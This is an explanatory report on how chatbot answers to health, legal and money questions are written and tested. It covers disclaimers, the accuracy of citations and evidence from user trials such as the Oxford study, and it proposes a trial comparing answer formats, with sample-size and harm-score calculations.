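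The main objection to disclaimers is that they can become a substitute for care. A disclaimer moves responsibility to the reader, who usually can't spot the mistake, and lets a company feel it has dealt with the problem. TechRepublic's *AI Chatbot Warnings May Not Stop Hallucinations, Researchers Say* (2026) advises organisations that use chatbots for high-stakes advice to keep audit trails, review processes and ways to pass a case to a person, because a disclaimer doesn't show that anyone will check the answer. This is a good argument against relying on disclaimers, but it doesn't justify removing them.

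Sharma and colleagues want a disclaimer in every medical answer, adapted to how serious the case is and how likely the reader is to misunderstand. Reis considers a generic disclaimer or a referral the minimum standard for any medical answer. Heeding "AI can make mistakes" takes a moment, but a reader who follows the advice to "see a doctor" may lose a day's pay and take the next warning less seriously. A disclaimer can therefore go on every answer, but a referral should be included only when its likely benefit justifies the burden on the reader.

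### Writing caveats that readers can use

The generic disclaimer belongs in the app, outside the answer, where it doesn't push anything else down the page. Any caveats in the answer itself should be specific to the question.

For the reader with the headache, a typical caveat might be: "I'm not a doctor, and this isn't medical advice. If you're concerned, please consult a healthcare professional." The phrase "if you're concerned" makes the decision to get help depend on how worried the reader is. This could send an anxious person with a small bump to hospital while leaving a calm person with bleeding inside the skull at home.

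A better version would be: "Go to an emergency department now if you've vomited more than once since the fall, or if you feel confused or unusually drowsy. I don't know what medicines you take, so go now if you take a blood thinner, even if you feel fine." Unlike "I'm not a doctor", which is just as true, the caveat about medicines concerns something the reader knows and the model doesn't, and it tells the reader what to do.

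The answer should say that a reader with none of the listed signs can stay at home, and what would change that advice. Otherwise the reader can't tell whether the list is complete, and may go to hospital anyway or dismiss the whole answer as boilerplate.

Caveats on legal questions are also more useful when they tell the reader what to do. An answer to a tenant with an eviction notice could say, "The time you have to respond depends on where you live, and it may be only a few days, so call a tenants' advice line today with the notice in front of you." This gives the tenant something to do before the deadline, which "This isn't legal advice" does not.

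No experiment has compared how specific caveats like these and generic ones affect what readers do. The closest evidence is that health-specific cards lowered trust more than general cards did. This shows that specific warnings can have more effect, but not that they lead to better decisions. The main argument for specific caveats is the arithmetic about referrals.

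## Giving sources that most readers will not open

A tenant who reads "call a tenants' advice line today" knows what to do next, while a row of links after the answer only gives them something to look up. People click a cited source in about 1% of visits to Google pages with an AI summary. To readers who don't click, the links suggest that somebody has already compared the answer with its sources, so there is no need to check.

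A citation can falsely signal that an AI system read the source. *Quantifying Claim Smoothing by LLM Research Agents* (Singha Roy, Wadhwa and Durrett, 2026) tested systems that search the web and write long reports with citations. One of them, GPT-5.6 Luna, opened only 19% of the pages it cited.

### What citations do to trust

In *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers* (2025), Ding, Facciani and colleagues asked 303 people to put ten questions of their own to a chatbot and rate their trust in each answer from 1 to 10. The researchers randomly assigned people to see zero, one or five citations. Each citation was a small number that showed a web address when the mouse passed over it. Some people saw addresses from a Google search for pages relevant to the answer, while others saw addresses drawn at random from earlier participants' questions, so an answer about the moon might cite a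 page about tax.

Average trust was 7.73 with no citations, 8.10 with one and 8.17 with five. The difference between one and five could be due to chance. Ding and colleagues conclude that even random citations raised trust, but their figures support this only weakly. Relevant citations raised trust by about 0.39 points and random ones by about 0.13, and the smaller increase could be due to chance. The analysis also treated each person's ten ratings as if they came from ten different people, which makes every difference look more certain than it is.

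People hovered over a citation in 193 of the 1,976 answers that had one, and they trusted those answers less. People who already doubt an answer have more reason to check it, so this doesn't show that checking lowers trust. People who had looked at a random citation didn't trust the chatbot's later answers any less, so they may not have noticed that its address was irrelevant.

In a much larger experiment, reported in *Human Trust in AI Search*, Li and Aral (2025) showed 4,927 US adults search answers on nine topics, including gun control and vaccines. Of these, 785 saw Google's AI answers with clickable references, and 814 saw the same text without them. References raised average trust by 0.09 on a seven-point scale, and by more among people without a college degree. In some answers, the researchers replaced one reference with a broken link or an irrelevant page. Trust in these answers was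 only 0.02 points lower, which could be chance, and the true drop is unlikely to be much more than 0.05.

Li and Aral also looked at people whose first answer contained a bad reference, because people spent the most time on the first answer. They again found no sign that anyone had noticed it. Some people may have noticed without changing their ratings, and others may have opened one of the good links instead.

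Both effects are small, so a list of sources won't make most readers gullible. But Li and Aral's participants trusted answers with a bad reference about as much as answers without one. Readers who don't open the links can learn something from them only if cited answers are more reliable.

### How accurate citations are now

In April 2026, *BMJ Open* published an audit of ChatGPT, Gemini, Grok, DeepSeek and Meta AI. According to BMJ Group's *Half of answers to evidence based questions “somewhat” or “highly” problematic*, the researchers asked 250 health questions in total, and no chatbot provided a fully accurate reference list. CIDRAP's *AI chatbots provide poor answers to medical questions half the time* reports that the references' median completeness score was 40%. The researchers designed the questions to push the chatbots towards misinformation, so ordinary questions might have produced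 better answers.

The audit took place in February 2025, and the researchers note that chatbots don't use live data by default. A model that hasn't searched the web has no retrieved source to cite, and newer models still invent references in this situation. In December 2025, Uçar, Bostan and colleagues (2026) asked three chatbots patients' questions about the skin disease rosacea, with web search off, and then asked for the references behind each answer. The chatbots gave 298 references, and the researchers could find no matching publication for some of them.

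Chatbots that search the web rarely invent links. More often, they cite a real page that doesn't support the sentence beside it. In *Characterizing Web Search by Conversational LLM Agents*, Amani, Lee and colleagues (2026) studied conversations donated by 613 users of ChatGPT, Claude, Grok and DeepSeek, and ran further tests. Only 1% to 2% of the cited links were invented, but only 30% to 46% of all claims had a citation next to them that supported them. Many other claims had support in another citation or in a search result the chatbot hadn't cited. At least 15% to 20% had no support in any page the search had found.

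Onweller, Lumer and colleagues (2026), in *Cited but Not Verified*, found a similar pattern in research reports by 14 models. For the leading models, at least 94% of the links worked and at least 80% led to a relevant page, but the page supported only 39% to 77% of the cited claims. The method may make the models look worse than they are, because it applied each citation to all the uncited sentences before it in the passage, including some that the model may not have meant it to cover. In another test, *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026) found that the share of supported claims was 78% for OpenAI Deep Research and 94% for Claude with search. The rate depends on the system and the test, and a reader can't tell from a link which rate applies.

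Singha Roy and colleagues tested newer models for a subtler fault, conclusions that are stronger than the cited evidence as a whole supports. Across four sets of questions, 25% to 27% of GPT-5.6 Sol's conclusions had this fault, compared with 45% to 54% of Claude Opus 5.5's and 85% to 93% of Gemini Deep Research's. The standard was strict, because language models did the scoring and one of them looked for evidence against each conclusion. The fault is hard for even a careful reader to catch, because the source they open may agree with the conclusion while the evidence against it is in another source.

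Answers can also become more accurate while their citations get worse. The Miami Herald's *How accurate are Google's AI overviews?*, reprinted from The New York Times, describes a test of 4,326 Google searches by the AI company Oumi. Between October 2025 and February 2026, the share of AI Overviews that were correct rose from 85% to 91%, but among the correct ones, the share whose links didn't fully support them rose from 37% to 56%. Google objected that the test questions contained errors and didn't reflect what people search for.

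One AI Overview in the test gave 1987 as the year Bob Marley's home became a museum, but the museum opened in 1986. The answer cited three pages. One didn't give the date, one was inexact, and the third gave both years, so a reader who opened all three still wouldn't have known which year was right.

### Reasons to keep the sources

Some readers open sources, and many more say in surveys that they do. Li and Aral's participants were slightly more willing to share an answer with a friend when it had references.

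Requiring a model to cite sources might also make it less likely to guess. In the conversations that Amani and colleagues studied, ChatGPT's claims scored 3.47 out of 5 for factual accuracy when the citation beside them supported them, and 2.84 when nothing ChatGPT had found supported them. But well-known facts are easier to get right and easier to find a source for, so citing may not have caused the difference.

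The same team also ran a fairer comparison, giving models the same questions with and without web search. Searching raised GPT-5.3's accuracy score from 2.81 to 3.50, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 3.41 without it and 3.29 with it. This supports letting some models search. Whether requiring citations also improves accuracy remains a reasonable guess, because a model can search without showing links.

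### Can a few checkers protect everyone else?

The best argument for source lists is that not every reader has to use them. Suppose a newspaper article has 10,000 readers and 100 of them check its sources. If one of those 100 finds a mistake and reports it, the newspaper can correct the article for everyone who reads it afterwards.

This works less well for AI answers because readers may not see the same text. According to the New York Times article, Google may generate a new response each time, so the same search can produce a correct answer and then a wrong one seconds later. If 10,000 people each get their own answer and 1% check, 9,900 answers go unchecked, and the 100 people who check may protect only themselves. Even if one of them reports a mistake, the company has to find the cause before it can protect anyone else.

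Journalists and regulators can do more because they look for patterns. The European Broadcasting Union (EBU)'s *News Integrity in AI Assistants* describes a study in which journalists from public broadcasters evaluated more than 3,000 AI answers about the news. They found serious sourcing problems in 31% of them, according to DW, a German broadcaster that took part. The EBU and its members are now pressing regulators to enforce existing laws, and want independent monitoring to continue. The Guardian's reporting on liver tests had a more direct effect, since Google removed some of the summaries.

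This kind of checking can protect many people, but only after the problem has come to light. It doesn't help a traveller deciding tonight whether a sore calf needs a doctor. It is a good reason to keep sources available, but a company shouldn't count them as protection for the person reading the answer.

The company can also check the citations before the reader sees them. Onweller and colleagues and Oumi both used language models to compare claims with the pages cited for them. A company could do the same and remove or reword any claim the page doesn't support. The checking model will make mistakes too, but it can check every answer instead of 1% of them.

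### Making the check shorter

Most chatbots leave the hardest part of checking to the reader. *Spatial Visual Analytics for Multi-Document Summary Verification* (2026) points out that a citation in ChatGPT or NotebookLM leads to the source, but the reader still has to decide whether the source supports the claim. Ouyang and Narechania analysed 1,517 references from nine chatbots and concluded that current designs often reduce references to "static decorations".

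Naming the source in the sentence can shorten the check. *Attribution, Citation, and Quotation* (2025), a survey of research on AI text that cites evidence, lists this as one of six citation styles but finds that links placed after a claim are the most common. Suppose a chatbot tells the reader with the credit-card debt, "You have 20 days to respond [1][2][3]." The reader can't tell where the deadline comes from without opening the links. "According to the Florida courts' guide for defendants, you have 20 days to respond" lets a reader in Texas see that the answer may not apply to them. If the sentence named a company selling debt relief instead, the reader could be wary.

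There is little evidence that readers would use this information. Ding and colleagues tested links rather than sources named in the text, as did Li and Aral. In the experiment by Warren and colleagues, icons for the sources did little to change people's ratings. But naming the source adds only a few words, and it is the only one of these designs that also works in a voice assistant without any extra reading.

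An answer can also include a short quotation from the source beside the claim. If the claim is that a medicine is safe in pregnancy and the quotation is "no harm seen in 40 pregnancies", the reader can see that the claim goes too far. With only a link, the reader would have to open the source to see this.

*PaperTrail* (2026) takes this idea further by splitting an answer into separate claims and matching each one with evidence from research papers. The researchers compared it with an ordinary design in which people clicked a highlighted part of the answer to see the source's exact words. The 26 participants worked in research-oriented roles, so the comparison is a poor guide to what lay readers would do with either design.

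A simple program can confirm that a quotation appears word for word on the cited page. It can't detect whether the model has taken the words out of context, so the company would still need the fuller check. But the program should at least block invented quotations, which would probably convince readers more than an invented link.

A company can also give one decisive source instead of ten. Ding and colleagues' results suggest that this wouldn't lower trust much, since people trusted answers with one citation about as much as answers with five. More people looked at a citation at least once when there were five (59 of 101, compared with 24 of 96), but five numbers are also easier to hover over by accident, and people can look at a web address without checking the claim.

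A long list of sources isn't a sign of careful research. When Onweller and colleagues raised the limit on a model's searches and other tool calls from 2 to 150, the share of cited claims that the sources supported fell from 79% to 17% for GPT-5.4 and from 80% to 58% for Claude Opus 4.6. They varied the amount of searching, not the number of links shown, so this doesn't prove that shorter lists are more accurate.

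One source is enough when an authority can settle the question, such as a court for a deadline or a drug's official leaflet for its maximum dose. When good studies disagree, citing only one would hide the disagreement. If that disagreement could change what the reader should do, the answer should name the best source on each side and state what each found.

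## Assembling the answer and testing it on readers

Suppose a woman has been taking a combined contraceptive pill containing levonorgestrel for two months. She tells a chatbot that her left calf has been sore since yesterday and asks whether the pill could have given her a blood clot. In 2013, the European Medicines Agency estimated that 5 to 7 in 10,000 women who take this kind of pill get a clot in a year, compared with about 2 in 10,000 women who don't take one and aren't pregnant.

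A typical answer would probably be accurate but hard to act on. *CARE-Bench* (Hua, Na and Ayubcha, 2026) gives a real example, ChatGPT-5.5's reply to someone who said only that they felt dizzy and asked what to do. The reply advised sitting down and sipping water, then listed about a dozen signs that called for an ambulance, then possible causes, and ended with four questions. Hua and colleagues think the questions were the right next step, but that a dizzy person would struggle to find them at the end.

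A similar answer for the woman with the sore calf might read like this invented one, with four links underneath:

> Calf pain is common and usually has a harmless cause, such as a muscle strain, cramp or dehydration. However, combined contraceptive pills can increase the risk of blood clots, including deep vein thrombosis (DVT). Some studies suggest the risk may be around three times higher than in women who don't take the pill, although clots are still rare and individual risk varies. Possible symptoms of DVT include pain, swelling, warmth, redness and tenderness, but some people have no symptoms. A clot can travel to the lungs and cause chest pain or shortness of breath, which may be life-threatening. It may help to rest the leg, stretch gently and drink plenty of water. You could also monitor your symptoms and, if they persist or get worse, or if you're concerned, consider speaking to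 a healthcare professional, who can assess your situation. I'm an AI and can make mistakes, and this information is not a substitute for professional medical advice.

A redesigned answer could be:

> You should see a doctor today if your sore calf is swollen, warm or a different colour from the other one, because you may have a blood clot, which can kill you if it reaches your lungs. If you're short of breath or have chest pain, you should call an ambulance now. If you have none of these signs, you probably have a strain and can wait, but you should check both legs again tonight and tomorrow. Your medical history is the main thing that could change this advice. If you've had a clot before, or you've had an operation or spent days in bed in the past month, you should see a doctor today even if your calves look the same. According to the European Medicines Agency, 5 to 7 in 10,000 women on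 this kind of pill get a clot in a year, compared with about 2 in 10,000 who aren't on the pill or pregnant, so the pill causes about 3 to 5 extra clots per 10,000 women. These figures cover all women on the pill, and your risk today is much higher if your calf is swollen.

The last two sentences are there because the agency's figures could mislead her. A risk of 7 in 10,000 is far below a 2% threshold for seeing a doctor, so a woman with a swollen calf who took that figure as her own risk would stay at home.

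Some of the choices in this version have much better support than others.

| Choice | Basis |
|---|---|
| Give both risks out of 10,000, and the difference | Strong evidence that rates make differences easier to calculate, but no test of this wording |
| Leave out "three times higher" | Consistent evidence that relative changes are more persuasive than absolute ones |
| Give a range instead of "may" and "some studies suggest" | Large experiments in which a range cost little trust |
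| Name a sign and a deadline | Indirect evidence from blood-test displays and the road-salting game |
| Put the action first, with the reason | An inference from research on memory |
| Leave out the icon array | A judgement about this question, since an array would show almost nobody affected |
| Name one source in the sentence | Mostly a guess, though one citation earned about as much trust as five |
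| State only the uncertainty that could change the action | A guess, since no experiment has tested the whole rule |

The riskiest choice in the answer is the medical advice to wait. If a missed clot is 50 times as bad as a needless visit, that advice is right only if fewer than about 2 in 100 women with a sore but normal-looking calf have a clot. The agency's figures don't show whether the rate is that low, so a company would need clinical data and a doctor's approval before giving this answer to anyone. It would also need to find out what readers do with the answer.

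### The Oxford trial

*Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, *Nature Medicine*, February 2026) provides the best evidence on what lay people do with medical chatbots. Three doctors wrote ten scenarios and agreed on the right action for each: self-care, a routine GP appointment, urgent primary care, an emergency department or an ambulance. In one scenario, a 20-year-old student suddenly gets a severe headache at the cinema. Four other doctors, who didn't know the agreed actions, listed the conditions each patient might have. The scenarios included irrelevant details about the patient's life, so participants had to work out what mattered.

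Between August and October 2024, the researchers recruited 1,298 UK adults and gave each up to two scenarios. They randomly assigned people to use GPT-4o, Llama 3, Command R+ (which searches the web) or any source they would normally use at home. Most of the last group, the control group, used a search engine or went straight to a website they trusted, usually the National Health Service's. Everyone then chose an action and named the conditions behind the choice. Each group provided 600 responses. The researchers also gave the scenarios directly to the models.

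| | Named a relevant condition | Chose the right action |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o alone | 94.7% | 64.7% |
| Llama 3 alone | 99.2% | 48.8% |
| Command R+ alone | 90.8% | 55.5% |
| Average of the models alone | 94.9% | 56.3% |
| People using a model | under 34.5% | under 44.2% |
| Control group | 47% | about 43% |

The control group's 47% comes from heise online's *ChatGPT as a doctor replacement?*, because the paper shows it only in a chart. People using a model chose the right action about as often as the control group but were significantly worse at naming a relevant condition. All the groups tended to underestimate how urgent the case was. The university's press release, *New study warns of risks in AI chatbots giving medical advice* (Bean, Rocher and colleagues, 2026), describes chatbots as less helpful than search engines, which is fair for naming conditions but not for choosing what to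 do.

The gap between 94.9% and 34.5% probably exaggerates how much worse people using the models did than the models alone. A response counted as correct if any condition in it was on the doctors' list, so a longer response had more chances to match, and participants named only 1.33 conditions on average. The choice of action is a fairer comparison because models and people both had to pick one of five options. The models alone did better on that choice by about 12 points or more on average, although the difference for Llama 3 could be due to chance.

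People who had used GPT-4o were more likely than the control group to say they would recommend language models for medical questions, even though they had made no better choices than that group. A company that relied on satisfaction ratings would have counted the chatbot as a success.

### Where the information was lost

Participants didn't give the models all the information in their scenarios. The models named a relevant condition in about 95% of cases when they had the whole scenario, but in only 66% to 73% of conversations with participants. The researchers read 30 of the conversations. In 16 of them, the user's first message gave only part of the necessary information, and the user mentioned more symptoms later in only 7 of those 16. One person whose scenario described gallstones didn't tell the chatbot where the pain was, how bad it was or how often it came.

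Participants also failed to use roughly half or more of the chatbot's correct suggestions, as fewer than 34.5% of their final responses named a relevant condition. The models suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, and 34% of these were relevant. Of the conditions participants named, 39% were relevant, only slightly better than if they had picked from the chatbot's suggestions at random.

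Small differences in what people typed also changed the advice they got. Two participants with the same scenario, a bleed around the brain, told GPT-4o about a terrible headache, a stiff neck and sensitivity to light. It advised one to lie down in a dark room and the other to get emergency care. Only the second had mentioned that the headache came on suddenly, and the chatbot could have asked the first about that.

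Lay people may leave out such details because they don't know which ones matter. *LexPilot* (2026) reports a small study of this problem in law, in which 16 students read about a civil case for two minutes and then described it from memory to a legal assistant. The eight law students included 86.6% of the key details, compared with 68.1% for the other eight, although the law students' messages were only slightly longer.

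A better-written answer can reduce how much is lost between the reply and the reader's decision by giving the reader one action instead of several possible diagnoses. It can also make up for some of what the reader left out, but only for signs the writer thought to include. The woman with the sore calf didn't say whether it was swollen, but the redesigned answer tells her what to do if it is.

### What exams and simulated users miss

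Bean and colleagues checked whether tests without human participants would have predicted their results. They scored the models on 236 multiple-choice questions from medical licensing exams that covered the same conditions. The models usually passed, and in 26 of 30 comparisons they scored higher than their users did at choosing the right action. In several cases, a model scored above 80% on the exam questions while fewer than 20% of its users got the scenario right. Exam questions don't test whether users can give the model the relevant facts or understand its answer.

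The researchers then replaced the participants with simulated users. They told GPT-4o to play a patient without medical knowledge, gave it a scenario and had it consult each of the three models, for 300 conversations in total. The simulated users chose the right action 57.3% of the time and named a relevant condition 60.7% of the time, both well above the real participants' rates. Their accuracy on a scenario only weakly predicted how often real people chose the right action for it, and didn't predict how often real people named a relevant condition.

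A likely reason is that a model keeps its medical knowledge even when prompted to ignore it, so it may mention the symptoms that matter and recognise the right suggestion. It also behaves much the same way every time. In 26 of the 30 combinations of scenario and model, either all ten simulated users chose the right action or none did, whereas real people given the same scenario disagreed with one another.

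Newer simulated users may be more realistic. The *KMed-31B Technical Report* (2026) describes a medical model whose developers vary how much a simulated user reveals in the first message, based on 10,965 real conversations. This could reproduce some of what people leave out, but not what they do with the reply. *Dataset Signatures in Human-LLM Interactions and User Modeling* (2026) warns that the choice of real conversations could change both how simulated users behave and what researchers conclude about the chatbot. Simulated users are still useful for finding obvious failures before a trial, such as a chatbot that never asks whether symptoms began suddenly.

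### What expert and model graders miss

Expert grading has a different weakness because it doesn't measure what readers do with an answer. *Millions Ask Chatbots About Their Health. Too Many Answers Could Hurt Them* (Klaus and MacCarthy, 2026) describes NOHARM, a benchmark of 100 clinical cases that 29 physicians helped to develop. The share of responses with the potential for severe harm ranged from 8.9% for GPT 5.5 to 24.5% for Llama 4 Maverick. These figures are a good reason to fix the advice, but they don't show how many people would come to harm, because some readers would ignore a dangerous answer and others would misread a safe one. A benchmark like this also can't be used to choose between the two calf answers if physicians consider both medically acceptable.

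Experts may prefer answers that readers find harder. In *Faithful or Just Plausible?* (2026), five physicians and ten lay people rated chatbots' answers to patients' questions. Lay people tended to find ChatGPT's answers harder to understand when physicians rated them as more complete and accurate. The lay people rated every model favourably, so their opinions would not have revealed a problem either. Fifteen raters are too few to settle this, but a company that trains a model on expert ratings of completeness should expect longer answers.

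Researchers increasingly use language models instead of people to grade answers. *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (2026) reviewed 134 studies that did this, 90 of which used an OpenAI model as a judge. *DischargeBench* (2026), which tests how well chatbots explain hospital discharge instructions, uses models as both patient and judge. A model judge processes the whole answer, but a frightened reader may stop after the first paragraph and miss an urgent instruction in the fourth.

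*CARE-Bench* comes closer to measuring what matters because it scores the action that an answer communicates. It tested 11 models on 269 messages, some of which didn't contain enough information to choose a level of care. When the right step was to ask for more information, only 33.5% of answers did so, even though the prompt had told the models to be brief, safe and action-oriented. The others often recommended care too soon. But GPT-5.5 decided which action each answer communicated, and a lay reader might have understood a different one. Fraile Navarro and colleagues found with ChatGPT Health's test cases that turning free text into a single label can itself change the score.

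### Trials since then

The three models in the Oxford trial are now old. Newer ones know more medicine, but Bean and colleagues say it is unclear whether this will help real users or only widen the gap between what the models can do alone and what people can do with them. Several later studies involve lay people, but most don't measure which action participants chose.

The most encouraging result for the redesigned answer comes from a different technology, a symptom-assessment app. In a trial by Kopka, Wang and colleagues (2025), *Technology-supported self-triage decision making*, the app raised the share of people who chose the right level of care from 53.2% to 64.5%, while a language model made no difference. Such apps usually ask a series of questions and end with one recommendation, which should reduce both kinds of loss that the Oxford team found. The trial doesn't show that this is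 why the app worked. The app was also a high-performing one, and others may be much less accurate. *Accuracy of online symptom assessment applications, large language models, and laypeople* (Kopka, von Kalckreuth and Feufel, 2025), a review of 19 studies, found that app accuracy ranged from 11.5% to 90.0%.

Google's *SymptomAI* (Breda, Yousif and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a chatbot diagnoses more accurately when it asks questions. The study randomly assigned 13,917 Fitbit users to five styles of interview about their own symptoms. The four styles that drew out more information were on average about 28% more accurate than letting the user lead the conversation. An answer counted as accurate if the right diagnosis was among the chatbot's top five. The researchers could check this only for people who later reported a diagnosis from a health professional, so the results omit anyone who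 should have seen a doctor and didn't.

Other studies measured opinions or had no comparison group. *A prospective randomized study of patient-centered AI for clinical visit preparation* (2026), offered to 5,960 US adults through Google's health app, found that people who used a specialised chatbot more often felt prepared for a doctor's appointment. Live Well News' *Google's AI chatbot took medical histories from 98 real patients* (2026) reports that physicians watched every conversation and never had to stop one for safety reasons, but the study had no comparison group.

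A Chinese trial may provide a better answer. It enrolled 6,360 people, gave each person one of 48 scenarios, and compared DeepSeek with a search engine. People chose a level of care before and after using their assigned tool. The trial finished in July 2025, but the registry record reproduced by Syfrah (2025) contains no results. When results appear, the exclusions will deserve scrutiny. The researchers planned to exclude DeepSeek users who finished in under six minutes, but search engine users only if they finished in under three. If hurried people choose badly, this rule could bias the comparison in DeepSeek's favor.

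Studies that follow what people do about their own symptoms are rarer still. Cheng (2026), in *Artificial intelligence (AI)-supported symptom self-assessment*, summarises one that examined patients' actual care after they used an AI symptom checker. That study concluded that the patients used health services more appropriately. But a review of health chatbots, *Mapping applications and evaluations of LLM-enabled AI chatbots for health purposes*, found that the evidence on whether people follow a chatbot's advice came largely from what people said they intended to do.

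### A direct comparison of formats

These trials compared tools or styles of interview, not ways of writing the same answer, so they can't show whether the redesigned calf answer works better than the typical one. A trial could test this by randomly giving each participant one of four versions:

- caveats and sources, as in the typical answer
- the main point first, with the reason
- the risks as numbers with icon arrays
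- an action threshold, meaning a sign, an action and a deadline

All four versions should contain the same medical facts and be about the same length. A fifth version could combine the best features, as the redesigned answer tries to do.

Each participant would imagine being a patient with particular signs. Only some scenarios would call for action. They should cover several medicines and a few legal or financial problems, since a result from a question about sore calves might not hold for one about an eviction notice. After reading the answer, the participant would choose what to do and when. Participants should be free to open links or search the web, and the researchers should record whether they do.

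The main outcome would be the action the reader chooses. Trust and confidence, which Zhou and colleagues measured in their study of warnings, could be secondary outcomes. *A primer on evaluation methods for large language models in healthcare* (2026) describes how hard it is to choose between an outcome that researchers can clearly attribute to the model and one with more clinical meaning, such as deaths. The reader's chosen action is easy to attribute to the answer, and it is much closer than a trust rating to what happens to the patient.

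A week later, the researchers would ask participants what someone with the same signs should do, and then what figure they had read. If the theory about gist is right, people who saw the main point or the threshold should still know what to do after most have forgotten the figure. The researchers would also give a short numeracy test at the start to find out whether icon arrays help people who struggle with numbers.

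Real readers need to know what to do, so it is fair to test the threshold version even though it practically tells participants which choice will count as correct. Participants would still have to match the patient's signs to the instruction. A more serious worry is that clear instructions make people follow bad advice, so the trial should include some wrong answers in every format, perhaps one in five. If readers follow wrong instructions more often when they are clear, the researchers can weigh that against the benefit of clarity when the instructions are right.

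The trial should also use the product that readers use. The Oxford team accessed its models through APIs, and *Challenges of Auditing* (2026) points out that the instructions, tools and safeguards around a model may differ between an API, ChatGPT and ChatGPT Health. This matters less when comparing fixed texts, but a company still has to check that its app produces the winning format.

### How many people the trial needs

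In the Oxford trial, up to about 44% of people using a model chose the right action. Suppose a better format would raise this to 54%, which is close to what the models achieved alone. With the usual 5% limit on false positives and an 80% chance of detecting a real rise of this size, the number of people needed for each version is

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.44 × 0.56 + 0.54 × 0.46) / 0.10² ≈ 388

The 1.96 comes from the 5% limit and the 0.84 from the 80% chance. The expression in the second pair of brackets reflects how much the results would vary by luck, and 0.10 is the rise to detect. About 400 people per version would therefore be enough, or 1,600 for all four. Paying each participant £2.25, as the Oxford team did, would cost £3,600 before other expenses.

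Some of the questions need more than 400 participants per version. Comparing three formats with the typical answer creates three chances for a format to look better by luck, and a simple correction for this raises the number to about 520 per version. If a quarter of participants don't return for the recall question, the researchers need to start with about 530 per version to finish with 400. Showing that a format's benefit is 10 points larger for less numerate readers than for the others would take about 1,550 per version, if the two groups are the same size. With only 400, results by numeracy would be useful mainly as a guide for the next trial.

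### Scoring the harm

The share of readers who choose correctly is easy to understand, but it gives a missed emergency the same weight as an unnecessary trip to hospital. The Oxford trial's main score treated going to an emergency department and staying in bed as equally wrong for someone who needed an ambulance, although the researchers also reported overestimates and underestimates separately.

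A harm score can use the same weighing of errors that sets the action threshold. If w is the number of needless actions that would be as bad as one missed action, then

harm per reader = (w × missed actions + needless actions) / number of readers

The table applies this to two invented answers, each with 1,000 readers, 100 of whom need to act. It assumes that a missed action is 50 times as bad as a needless one.

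| | Answer X | Answer Y |
|---|---|---|
| Missed actions, among the 100 who need to act | 40 | 5 |
| Needless actions, among the other 900 | 90 | 300 |
| Readers who choose correctly | 870 | 695 |
| Total harm | 40 × 50 + 90 = 2,090 | 5 × 50 + 300 = 550 |
| Harm per reader | 2.09 | 0.55 |

Answer X leads to 175 more correct choices than Answer Y but does almost four times as much harm. Answer Y would still do less harm with a different weight, as long as a missed action is more than 6 times as bad as a needless one.

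Which answer is better depends on how many readers need to act. Suppose the rate of each kind of mistake stays the same, but only 10 of the 1,000 readers need to act. Answer X now misses 4 people and sends 99 needlessly, for a total harm of 299. Answer Y misses 0.5 on average and sends 330 needlessly, for a total of 355, so Answer X is better. The ranking changes when about 1.3% of readers need to act.

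A trial will probably include a far higher share of urgent cases than a chatbot sees, because otherwise it would need thousands of participants to observe a few missed ones. Its raw harm score could therefore favour an answer format that does more harm in everyday use. The researchers should publish both error rates for each format, so that a company can recalculate the score using its own readers' mix of cases and its own weight for a missed urgent case.
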